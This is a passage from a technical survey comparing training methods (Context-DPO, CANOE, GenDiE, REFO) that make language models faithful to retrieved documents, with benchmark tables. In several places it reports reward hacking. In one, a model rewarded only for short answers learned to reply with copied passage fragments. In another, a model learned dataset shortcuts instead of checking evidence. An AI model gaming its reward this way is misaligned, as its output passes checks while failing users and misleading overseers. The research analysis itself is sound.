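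Telling a model to be strictly faithful can remove these notes. Zahraei and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to report only the document's content, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement. The prompt raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to opposing documents from 78.6 to 96.1 percent. But Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness fell from 86.7 to 80.1 percent, and on social stereotypes it fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent. Gemma had often reported the stereotype and added a disclaimer. When the prompt forbade disclaimers, Gemma didn't always simply report the stereotype.

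A better instruction would ask the model to report the source accurately and allow it to add a clearly separate comment. Preference pairs could teach this by favouring such answers over ones that mix corrections into the report, but Context-DPO's pairs don't.

None of this applies when the user wants advice rather than a summary of what the source says. A parent who asks how a baby should sleep should get the safe answer, even if the retrieved document recommends something unsafe.

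## Do newer training methods follow context better than preference pairs?

Several newer methods have outscored Context-DPO in their own experiments, sometimes by wide margins. Most of these experiments also changed the data, the prompt or the way the model searches for an answer, so they are weak evidence against the preference loss itself. The evidence is better for generating new training answers as the model changes, which can also be done with a preference loss. One study trained the same starting model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and DPO improved the use of context most.

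### What fixed pairs cannot do

KnowPO and Context-DPO build their pairs before preference training starts and use the same ones throughout. Some of the rejected answers may be mistakes the model never made, and the model stops making others as it trains. For example, once a model has stopped answering "Joe Biden" when the passage says Harris, it can learn little more from that pair, even if it now wrongly answers "Mark Kelly".

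*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* shows that the gains from training on preference pairs can level off quickly. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on ConFiQA's pairs, the share of its ConFiQA answers that followed the context rose from 57.7 to 93.2 percent in the first 160 steps, then only to 96.1 percent in the remaining 640. Its much smaller gain on CounterFact showed that it still had a lot to learn about conflicts.

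Fixed preference pairs can also teach a model accidental patterns, such as the overlap in wording that Wangsajaya and colleagues studied. They found that later reinforcement learning mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects.

### How reinforcement learning replaces the pairs

Most of the reinforcement-learning work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers, and a rule gives each answer a reward rᵢ. The advantage of an answer measures how it compares with the rest of its group:

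Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the starting model.

Suppose a model reads the passage about Harris and writes seven answers, two saying "Harris" (reward 1) and five saying "Biden" (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so each "Harris" answer has an advantage of 1.58 and each "Biden" answer −0.63. The "Biden" answers serve as rejected answers, but they are mistakes the model has just made. If it later starts to answer "Kelly", training will make that answer less likely too.

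A group provides no training signal if all its answers get the same reward, because every advantage is zero. A model that never gives the context answer therefore can't learn to give it from this reward.

### CANOE

The method in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, called CANOE, applies GRPO to synthetic questions. Its designers started with about 30,000 Wikidata triples, using the same 41 relations as ConFiQA. GPT-4o wrote the questions and passages. The 10,000 training examples have four kinds of context:

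- **Straightforward** (2,000 examples): the passage states the answer.
- **Reasoning-required** (2,000): the answer depends on a chain of two to four facts.
- **Inconsistent** (1,000): passages from up to three different examples appear in random order, and the model has to find the relevant one.
- **Counterfactual** (5,000): the context is one of the kinds above, but with a false fact in place of a true one.

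Half of CANOE's examples support a true answer, whereas all of Context-DPO's contain planted falsehoods. But every context in CANOE contains an answer, so it never rewards a model for ignoring a useless context and answering from memory.

The model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It can earn three rewards, each worth 0 or 1:

1. **Accuracy.** The short answer must exactly match the key.
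2. **Proxy.** The model gets the question again, with its own long answer in place of the context, and must reach the right short answer.
3. **Format.** The response must have the required parts, correctly marked.

With the proxy reward, long answers don't need a separate judge. But it is a loose check, because a long answer can include unsupported claims and still lead to the right short answer. When the right answer is also factually true, the model might supply it from memory rather than from the context.

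Training clearly had to include some reward for the long answer. When ordinary GRPO rewarded only the short answers, Llama-3-8B learned to copy fragments of the passage. Asked to simplify a text about the Pokémon games, it replied only "Pocket Monsters Red and Green". GPT-4o rated the quality of its long responses at 23.5 on average, down from 64.3 before training. With the full method, the average was 79.7.

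The CANOE paper also reports results for an SFT baseline trained on the same 10,000 examples and for Context-DPO, rerun from its released code. The table gives accuracy in percent. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test with absurd passages, and FollowRAG uses real search results, which may not contain the answer.

| Model | Training | FaithEval | FollowRAG | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
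| Llama-3-8B | None | 52.0 | 44.8 | 57.4 |
| | SFT | 43.0 | 21.0 | 56.4 |
| | Context-DPO | 37.5 | 43.8 | 59.8 |
| | CANOE | 74.6 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 56.1 | 45.3 | 60.2 |
| | SFT | 50.3 | 41.7 | 58.4 |
| | Context-DPO | 45.7 | 43.7 | 60.6 |
| | CANOE | 70.5 | 50.2 | 72.4 |

The FollowRAG results are the best sign that CANOE's benefits extend beyond planted falsehoods. On FaithEval, Context-DPO unexpectedly made both models worse at following the passage. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* instead reports an improvement on FaithEval after DPO on ConFiQA's pairs. This disagreement, which may come from differences in prompts or training settings, makes CANOE's large lead on FaithEval hard to interpret.

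Training on false passages accounts for only part of CANOE's gain. Replacing these counterfactual examples with factual ones lowered Llama's average accuracy on the short-answer tests from 73.1 to 67.8 percent, compared with 51.9 percent without CANOE training.

### When reinforcement learning adds little

Reinforcement learning did much worse in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, which tested five versions of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Four rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions, and some of these added a bonus for good citations or for answers that the context made more probable. The fifth rewarded the answer given in the context when the context contradicted the model's memory.

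On CounterFact, the five versions raised the share of context answers by 0.4 to 3.6 points, from 55.8 percent. SFT on conflicts raised it by 6.2 points and DPO by 8.7. The best GRPO version gained only 1.7 points on average over four runs, while DPO gained 9.2.

GRPO with the plain answer reward did raise the model's score on HotpotQA, the source of its training questions, from 44.2 to 56.3. DPO improved adherence more, but it left the HotpotQA score unchanged in this model and lowered it by 3.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and by 9.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

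GRPO's gains may be small partly because the rewards in many groups didn't differ. For 61.3 percent of the training questions, all eight answers earned the same reward. A short round of SFT before GRPO made the context answer appear more often but hardly changed the share of such groups, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

These results don't directly contradict CANOE's. CANOE used larger models, more data, different rewards and a prompt that required reasoning, and the study explicitly excludes such methods from its conclusions. The version that rewarded context answers suggests this reward isn't enough by itself, although the researchers ran it only once. They also cite Mohammadi and colleagues, who found that GRPO beat DPO with a 14-billion-parameter model, but that study measured whether a model's written reasoning was faithful, which is a different problem.

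Rewarding a model for its answers doesn't encourage faithfulness that has no effect on the score. Zahraei and colleagues make this point about RLVR, which did not close the gap in faithful summarising that DPO had widened. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalises unsupported steps in the model's reasoning, and reports average gains over the best rival method of 7.29 percent in accuracy and 1.73 percent in faithfulness. The rival methods included SFT and ordinary GRPO but not DPO. *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) also uses SFT and GRPO as baselines.

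### Reinforcement learning can learn shortcuts too

Training on newly generated answers doesn't fix a badly designed set of questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* used GRPO to train models to answer when the context was sufficient and abstain when it wasn't. In some runs, the sufficient contexts came from one dataset and the insufficient ones from another, while in others each question appeared with both kinds of context.

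The table shows the errors of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. "Multi-hop" questions need several facts and "single-hop" questions need one.

| Training contexts | Multi-hop: answered without evidence | Multi-hop: abstained despite evidence | Single-hop: answered without evidence | Single-hop: abstained despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
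| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both kinds for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

With mismatched sources, the model learned to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence. Pairing the contexts removed most of this problem and raised the share of correct answers on counterfactual passages from 29.6 to 47.0 percent, even though the training data contained no such passages. Matching helped SCOPE's preference pairs in a similar way.

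### GenDiE

A long answer can be faithful in one sentence and invented in the next, but an ordinary preference pair judges it as a whole. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, describe a method called GenDiE that compares single sentences. If a is the better sentence and a′ the worse one, both following the same earlier text, training maximises

log P(a) + λ log σ( log [P(a) / (1 − P(a))] − log [P(a′) / (1 − P(a′))] ).

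P is the sentence's length-adjusted probability given the question, the passages and the earlier text. The first term is ordinary SFT. The second is a preference term that compares the odds of the two sentences without a reference model. Its weight is controlled by λ, which is set to 0.5.

In the first round, the better sentences come from reference answers, and the worse ones are generated by the model without the passages. In the next two rounds, the model generates both. It produces three candidates for each next sentence, which creates a tree of possible answers. The method selects the complete answer that best matches the reference. It then pairs each sentence in that answer with a rejected alternative if the model assigns the selected sentence a higher log-probability, log P(a), than the alternative.

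GenDiE can use the same scores to choose sentences when answering questions. At each step, it keeps the three best partial answers and tries three continuations of each.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ASQA, whose questions need paragraph-long answers, and tested it on ASQA and ConFiQA. In the table, the ASQA figure is an automatic score for how well the passages support the answer. The ConFiQA figure is the percentage of responses that contain the context answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while beam search keeps several partial answers.

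| Training | Decoding | ASQA | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Greedy | 65.3 | 34.6 |
| SFT | Beam search | 73.9 | 59.7 |
| GenDiE, reference sentences in every round | Greedy | 71.7 | 65.3 |
| GenDiE, whole answers instead of sentences | Greedy | 64.5 | 77.9 |
| GenDiE | Greedy | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| GenDiE | Beam search | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| GenDiE | Sentence search | 84.9 | 84.6 |

The rise from 34.6 to 84.6 percent on ConFiQA comes from both better training and better search. Beam search alone raised the SFT model's score by 25 points. GenDiE still led SFT by a large margin when both used the same decoding method, by 39 points with greedy decoding and 21 points with beam search.

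GenDiE's sentence-level training helped with long answers but not with short ones, where comparing whole answers scored higher on ConFiQA. Renewing the training data, instead of using reference sentences in every round, improved scores on both tests, with a gain of 8.4 points on ConFiQA. This is some of the most direct evidence for the limits of fixed data. However, Li and colleagues did not train a DPO model, so we don't know how GenDiE compares with training on ordinary preference pairs.

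### REFO

DPO itself can use fresh data. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, run it repeatedly on pairs that the model generates, with 1,000 new questions from MS MARCO in each of five rounds:

1. As in SSFO, the model's answer with the document is chosen over its answer without it.
2. A separate model scores both answers for faithfulness. The method discards pairs whose scores are too close and trains on the rest.
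3. The newly trained model and its previous version both answer with the document. The new answer is the chosen one if it scores sufficiently higher.
4. After up to two repetitions of the third step, the best model starts the next round.

A variant called Att-REFO also uses the model's attention. Its "lookback ratio" is the average attention to the context divided by the sum of that and the average attention to the answer written so far. The loss multiplies the DPO margin by

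(lookback ratio of the chosen answer / average lookback ratio in the dataset)ᵏ,

with k at 3 or 7, depending on the model. If k is 3, a chosen answer with a ratio 10 percent above average has its margin multiplied by 1.33, and one 10 percent below average by 0.73. Pairs whose chosen answers draw more heavily on the document therefore have more influence at the start.

Wang and colleagues support this idea by showing that attention to the context rose during REFO training. In one example, where a passage falsely stated that a season of *Chicago Fire* had 775 episodes, the attention ratio rose from 0.45 before training to 0.75 afterwards. But greater attention could be a result of greater faithfulness rather than its cause.

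The attention term sped up early learning but did not reliably improve the final model. Att-REFO beat plain REFO in only 10 of 21 comparisons on short-answer tests, and it followed instructions slightly worse with all three models. This isn't surprising, because the attention multiplier acts much like a larger β for some pairs, which makes updates stronger at first but also makes them fade sooner.

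Plain REFO beat Context-DPO on swapped names by 7.3 points with Llama-3-8B, 2.6 with Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 with Mistral-7B. SSFO is a closer comparison because it builds the same kind of pair as REFO, but only once. The SSFO paper and *REFO* report the same results, after rounding, for the untrained models and Context-DPO, so they appear to share a test procedure. On swapped names, REFO scored 8.9 points higher than plain SSFO with Llama but only about 1 point higher with the other two models, so repeated rounds don't always help much.

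### How the scores compare

The table shows results on conflicting contexts, in percent. The GenDiE results use greedy decoding, and the GRPO results are for the version with a plain answer reward.

| New method | Model | Test | Untrained | SFT | DPO on ConFiQA pairs | New method's score | Baselines retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANOE | Llama-3-8B | ConFiQA | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 | Yes |
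| | | Swapped names | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 | Yes |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | ConFiQA | 61.0 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 75.2 | Yes |
| | | Swapped names | 68.2 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 76.4 | Yes |
| GenDiE | Llama-3.1-8B | ConFiQA | – | 34.6 | – | 73.7 | SFT only |
| REFO | Llama-3-8B | Swapped names | 73.5 | – | 82.8 | 90.1 | Not stated |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Swapped names | 79.4 | – | 82.1 | 84.8 | Not stated |
| | Mistral-7B | Swapped names | 67.8 | – | 79.6 | 87.8 | Not stated |
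| GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | CounterFact | 55.8 | 62.0 | 64.6 | 56.9 | Yes |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. On ConFiQA's single-hop questions, Llama-3-8B without additional training scored 35.8 percent in Bi and colleagues' experiments, 69.7 percent in CANOE's and 81.9 percent in REFO's. Differences in prompts and scoring rules can evidently change scores more than any of the training methods in the table.

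CANOE's comparison has the same problem, because the CANOE models were prompted to reason before answering while the baselines used other prompts. The scoring is also as lenient as in the SSFO experiments, so it favours longer responses. Scoring the long answers instead of the short ones raised Llama's ConFiQA result from 80.9 to 92.3 percent, a bigger change than CANOE's 8-point lead over Context-DPO.

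The exact-match results are even more sensitive to format. CANOE raised Llama's average exact-match score by 22.6 points, but 8.9 of those points came from FiQA, the version of ConFiQA with true passages. Before CANOE training, Llama's responses contained the right answer for 59.3 percent of FiQA's questions but matched it exactly for only 11.4 percent.

A fairer test would train a DPO model on CANOE's questions, using the same reasoning prompt and pairs drawn from the model's own responses. A second DPO model could be trained the same way, but with new pairs in each round. Comparing the two would show how much fresh data helps. If CANOE still outperformed the second model, that would be better evidence that reinforcement learning itself helps.

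### Cost and simplicity

Training on fixed preference pairs takes much less compute. With 10,000 questions, two passes through the data and seven responses to each question, CANOE generates 140,000 responses during training, plus another answer for each response to calculate the proxy reward. Context-DPO generates nothing during training. SSFO needs about 1,600 responses for its 800 pairs, and can generate them all before training.

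REFO's compute needs fall between these, since it generates and scores new answers up to three times in each of its five rounds. GenDiE also needs more compute after training if it uses sentence search, because it generates up to nine candidates for every sentence.

Developers can also inspect fixed pairs before training and reuse them to find out what went wrong. With reinforcement learning, they have to check whether the model is exploiting the reward, as it did when it learned to answer every request with a copied fragment. For a team that mainly needs a small model to follow trusted documents, a few hundred pairs and a short DPO run are a sensible first attempt. Further rounds with new pairs are worth trying if the model still makes mistakes that the first set didn't cover.
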